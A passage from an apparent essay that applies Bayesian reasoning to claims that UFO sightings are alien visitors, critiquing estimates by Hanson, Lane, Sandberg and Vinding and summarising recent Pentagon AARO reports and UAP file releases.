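This reply shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that we should give it a probability of one in ten. That figure depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Giving "occasionally visible" a large share looks reasonable if the only other categories are "silent" and "obvious", but not if there are a hundred categories.

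If many of the reports were real encounters, the visitors must have been very careful not to leave unmistakable proof, such as a piece of their craft. Suppose that all thousand of Hanson's strong and dramatic reports were real, and that each encounter had a 1 per cent chance of leaving such proof. The chance that none of them did would be about 0.004 per cent. If only ten were real, it would be about 90 per cent. But mistakes, hoaxes and secret craft must then have produced the other 990 reports, so there is much less need to invoke visitors to explain the remaining ten.

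### Does the claim need extraordinary evidence?

Lane, whose dual-goals hypothesis gives alien visitors a motive for hiding, argues that scientists hold the idea of such visits to an unfair standard. They often quote Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Lane accepts the rule for claims that conflict with what we know about the world, such as the existence of goblins. But the arrival of an alien spacecraft would break no known law and overturn no established theory, so he thinks ordinary good evidence should be enough to make visitors a hypothesis worth considering, though he does not claim to have proved it.

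The prior probability of alien visitors should not be zero, but a claim can be improbable without breaking any law of nature, such as a claim to hold a winning lottery ticket. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of evidence needed depends on how improbable the claim is. If the prior is 1 in 10,000, the evidence has to favour visitors by a factor of about 10,000 to make them as likely as not.

Hanson replies that courts overcome worse odds. About one death in 1,000 is a murder, he says, and a victim has about 1,000 associates, so the prior that a particular person murdered a particular victim is about one in a million. Juries still convict, often without any single conclusive piece of evidence, so a small prior need not be decisive. However, courts know that murders happen and can study how often witnesses to them are right, whereas there is no confirmed alien visit to check witnesses against.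 The most impressive UFO reports are also selected from 100,000, and prosecutors don't choose accusations that way.

Lane also defends witnesses, citing laboratory studies which found that confident witnesses are usually accurate if nobody has influenced them since the event. He adds that scientists wrongly ignored sailors' reports of giant "rogue" waves until one struck a Norwegian oil platform in 1995, and that eyewitnesses helped to establish in 1803 that meteorites fall from space. These are good reasons to investigate reports, but physical evidence settled the question in both historical cases. Instruments on the platform recorded the wave, and chemists analysed the stones.

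### What the unexplained cases show

Investigators have found ordinary explanations for perhaps 95 per cent of UAP reports. Sceptics infer that the rest probably have ordinary explanations too. Lane compares this to drawing balls from a bin when a passing cloud hides 5 per cent of them. If all the visible balls are white, we can infer that the hidden ones are too, but only if the cloud hides every colour equally often. UAP reports have many unrelated causes, so he concludes that we can infer nothing about the unexplained cases from the explained ones.

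Some reports of unidentified objects would remain unexplained even if there were no visitors. If an ordinary sighting has a 5 per cent chance of going unexplained, because the witness was far away or the recording was poor, 100,000 ordinary sightings will leave about 5,000 unexplained. That number would vary by about 70 either way by chance, so ten real visitors among the 5,000 would make no noticeable difference. The number of unexplained reports is therefore not evidence for visitors, nor is it evidence against a few of them.

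The same reasoning applies to the single best report. If mistakes produce a report that strange once in every 100,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one among 100,000 reports. Finding one can then multiply the odds on visitors by at most 1.6. If mistakes produce one only once in 100 million reports, the factor could reach 1,000. Nobody has measured how often mistakes produce such reports.

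More cases add less evidence when they are not independent. Twelve independent cases that each favoured visitors by a factor of ten would together favour them by a factor of a trillion. But if the same kind of radar fault or optical illusion lies behind several of them, those cases together provide little more evidence than one.

Lane also argues that secret human technology becomes a worse explanation as time passes, because secrets come out. In his example, a sighting starts with a 99 per cent chance of being secret technology and a 1 per cent chance of being visitors, and any secret becomes public within 30 years. After 20 years without disclosure, he cuts the 99 per cent to a third and assigns the rest to visitors, raising their chance to 67 per cent.

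Bayes' rule gives a much smaller change. Twenty years of silence has a probability of one third if the object was secret technology and is certain if it was not. Odds of 99 to 1 against visitors therefore become 33 to 1, which raises their probability from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The example also leaves out the possibility that the report was a mistake, which doesn't become less plausible with age.

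### The stranger the report

The most discussed case took place in November 2004, while the US aircraft carrier Nimitz and the cruiser Princeton were training in the eastern Pacific. As Lane recounts it, Princeton's radar operator and other Navy witnesses reported unknown objects over several days and described a drop from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds. On 14 November, the four crew members of two fighters saw a white, wingless object 40 to 50 feet long, shaped like a Tic Tac mint, moving erratically above a patch of churning water. The object then shot out of sight. Another crew later filmed something in infrared. The public has seen only part of that video and none of the radar data.

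Lane argues that each ordinary explanation covers only part of the event, so several would have to be true together. That makes the case hard to dismiss, but the radar report also raises doubts. An object that fell 28,000 feet in 0.78 seconds, speeding up for half the distance and slowing down for the rest, would have reached about 22 kilometres a second and undergone 5,700 times Earth's gravity. If it weighed a tonne, it would have needed about 600 billion watts, six times the power of the laser array planned for Breakthrough Starshot. We would expect such a speed in thick air to produce a blast and heat, but Lane mentions neither.

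The more extreme a reported manoeuvre is, the more clearly it points to visitors if it happened, but the less likely it is to have happened. The chance that a visitor was responsible is the probability that the manoeuvre happened multiplied by the probability that a visitor caused it if it did. The table uses invented values to show how these two effects can cancel out.

| Reported manoeuvre | Chance that it really happened | Chance of a visitor if it did | Overall chance |
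| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly faster than a typical drone | 50% | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| Sharper turns than any known aircraft | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Thousands of times Earth's gravity | 0.001% | 50% | 0.0005% |

Several independent recordings of the same manoeuvre would solve the problem by raising the first probability without lowering the second. The Nimitz case has radar, eyewitnesses and infrared film, but they don't all cover the same event. The 0.78-second figure comes from the Navy witnesses' accounts of the radar, and nobody outside the government can check the data.

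### From one in 500 million to one in six

Sandberg (2021), in *UFOs*, uses Bayes' rule to estimate the odds on aliens. He starts at one in a billion, because he thinks intelligent life is rare and would probably have spread so widely that we would have noticed. He argues that blurry lights could equally well be drones or swamp gas, so they at most double the odds, to one in 500 million.

Sandberg contrasts the lights with a green blob that appears on every television channel and demands to see the UN Secretary General. He puts the chance of an elaborate prank or a psychotic episode at 1 in 1,000, so the footage would multiply his estimate by 1,000, to about two in a million. That would not convince him, but if he asked his friends and they had seen it too, he would raise his estimate to perhaps one in ten.

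His point about specific evidence is the best short answer to most UAP reports. His prior of one in a billion is much less secure, as he admits, because the arguments behind it could be wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they are wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of visitors if so, the prior should be at least 1 in 100,000.

Vinding, in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, reaches a far higher figure. He gives a 10 per cent chance that some advanced civilisation could have reached us by now, and a 10 per cent chance that such a civilisation would be around Earth, mainly to gather information. Multiplying the two gives a prior of 1 per cent that aliens are here. If they are, he puts the chance that they would leave no trace at 10 per cent, that we would occasionally see them at 30 per cent, and that they would be obvious at 60 per cent.

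If nobody has seen anything truly unusual, the probability that aliens are here falls to about 0.1 per cent. If people have occasionally seen truly unusual objects, he puts the chance of such sightings without aliens at 1.5 per cent, and his figures give a probability of about 17 per cent that aliens are here. He leans towards the view that people have seen such objects, but argues that even a probability of 0.1 per cent is high enough to matter for decisions about the long-term future.

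The 17 per cent figure assumes the hardest part to establish, which is that truly unusual objects exist. We have only reports of such objects, and we would expect some of those with or without aliens. If we describe the evidence as "many unresolved reports and no clear proof", it is nearly certain without aliens and at most 40 per cent likely with them. Updating on that evidence lowers Vinding's prior from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

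A prior of 1 per cent can still be meaningful when the true figure might be anywhere from 1 in a quadrillion to 1 in 2. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the average is 1.5 per cent. Nearly all of that average comes from the top of the range, so Vinding's estimate is reasonable only for someone who takes those high probabilities seriously.

### Vinding and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and reasoning, argues that people can almost ignore the idea that UFOs are aliens. Anyone able to cross interstellar space could watch us with machines the size of bacteria, so they would not need large, visible vehicles. If they wanted to hide, they would succeed. If they wanted to help and didn't mind being seen, people would not be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither, they would have taken the Solar System apart for its matter and energy.

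Vinding replies that there are other options. Visitors might usually hide but sometimes show themselves, to test our reactions, get us used to them or prevent a nuclear war that would ruin their study. He also points to the selection effect, since we could not exist if visitors had consumed the Solar System.

The second point is correct but weaker than it sounds. Suppose the starting probabilities are 10 per cent for visitors who consume everything, 1 per cent for quiet ones and 89 per cent for none. If we rule out the first group, any visitors must be quiet, but the probability that there are any rises only from 1 to 1.1 per cent. The first point gives possible motives but doesn't show that they are common. Yudkowsky also accepts that visitors could be hiding successfully, so the two disagree mainly about whether the reports are evidence of anything.

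### Polls and bets

In *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, Hanson describes a poll he ran on X, which asked for the chance that at least one seemingly incredible sighting in the last century was real and did not come from a human power. The median answer was about 1 in 77,000. His own was above 1 per cent, which put him in the top fifth. His respondents are not a representative sample of the public, and the question does not mention aliens, but the poll shows how far his view is from his readers'.

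| Who | Claim | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg | UFOs are aliens | 1 in 500 million |
| Median in Hanson's poll | At least one incredible sighting was real and not human | 1 in 77,000 |
| Vinding | Aliens are around Earth, if no sighting is truly unusual | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hanson | Same as in his poll | More than 1 in 100 |
| Vinding | Aliens are around Earth, if some sightings are truly unusual | About 1 in 6 |

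Econlib's *Alien Bet* (2021) sets out the terms of a bet on alien visits between Hanson and his friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson paid Caplan $10 upfront. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth during their lifetimes, he owes Hanson $10,000, plus 5 per cent for each year since 2021, which makes about $12,800 in 2026. Allowing for what Hanson could have earned by investing his $10, the bet is worth taking if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 1 in 1,000.

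Caplan's strict conditions require him to see aliens himself, technology so advanced that he can't imagine humans made it, or long, high-quality video that several leading news organisations have confirmed. The bet is about proof of a visit, so a probe that stayed hidden wouldn't meet the conditions. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar distinction in a comment on the bet, giving a 1 in 100 chance that intelligent life is visiting Earth but only 1 in 1,000 that the observed UFOs are its spacecraft.

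In 2023, Yudkowsky offered $150,000 against $1,000 that UFOs seen before 19 July of that year would not turn out to be aliens. Hanson thinks these odds fit his own estimate better than they fit the median in his poll. But they are weak evidence for his estimate over the median, because someone who bets against aliens at 150 to 1 earns less than 1 per cent on the money at risk, possibly after waiting for years. Even people who think the chance is one in a billion therefore have little reason to offer longer odds.

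### What the US government has found

The US Department of Defense investigates reports through its All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO). A Pentagon review of decades of sightings, published on 8 March 2024, found no evidence of aliens (Tucker, 2024, *Pentagon report*). In November 2024, AARO's *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024) listed 118 cases resolved during the reporting period and 174 more closed since then, all attributed to ordinary objects such as balloons, birds, drones, satellites and aircraft. Many other cases remained unresolved.

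The next annual report came out late, in July 2026. The Black Vault's *AARO Releases FY2025 UAP Report Months After Statutory Deadline* lists 319 new reports from June 2024 to May 2025 and notes that every resolved case had a conventional cause. MeriTalk reports 370 resolved cases, of which AARO attributed 238 to flares of sunlight reflected off satellites. AARO credits new modelling tools with helping to resolve the satellite cases. This is good evidence against Lane's view that we can learn nothing about the rest from explained cases, because better tools explained a large group of previously unexplained reports.

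The Debrief's *AARO’s Latest UAP Report Finds No Evidence of Exotic Technology* describes a database of nearly 2,000 reports, a small number of which continue to puzzle investigators. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia’s coast* (2026) describes an open case involving about 100 airborne objects and watercraft. So many airborne objects and boats near a coast with naval bases suggest human activity at least as strongly as extraterrestrial visitors.

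In May 2026 the government also began to publish its files, under a programme that President Trump had ordered. The first batch, released on 8 May, contained 162 photographs, videos and documents (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Releases UFO Files for Americans to Decide What’s Real*, 2026). They include astronauts' accounts from the 1960s of "particles" outside their spacecraft, and a government picture, based on eyewitness accounts, of a bronze metallic object that seemed to appear out of nowhere in 2023. Experts told Scientific American that the files were "nothing unexpected" (*The Pentagon just started releasing UFO files*).

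Quartz (2026) reports that the third batch, on 12 June, added more than 50 files, and that the government called all the cases unresolved and said it could not determine what the phenomena were. By mid-August, after five batches, AARO still had no verifiable evidence that any case involved extraterrestrial beings or technology, according to *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026). *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos* (Hanks, 2026) describes a study of 112 of the released videos, which met a new problem in working out whether the objects show anomalous abilities. The sixth batch, on 18 September, included documents about a military programme that studied aerospace threats, according to *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (CBS News, 2026).

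The videos naturally look mysterious, because the government chose cases it had not resolved. The lack of conclusive proof is mild evidence against visitors. If there were a one in five chance that the government would by now have obtained and published clear proof of visitors who were here and occasionally visible, finding none would divide the odds on visitors by 1.25. Anyone who suspects a cover-up will put that chance lower and learn even less from the files.

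*Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (Richardson, 2026) describes a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings, 250 of them in July alone, and a video of an unidentified object near a US Navy ship in the Middle East, both released on 20 November 2026. Cameras, radar and satellites improved enormously in the 74 years between the CIA report and its release. If visitors had caused even a small, steady share of the sightings, and hadn't become better at hiding as our instruments improved, we should have at least one clear recording by now.
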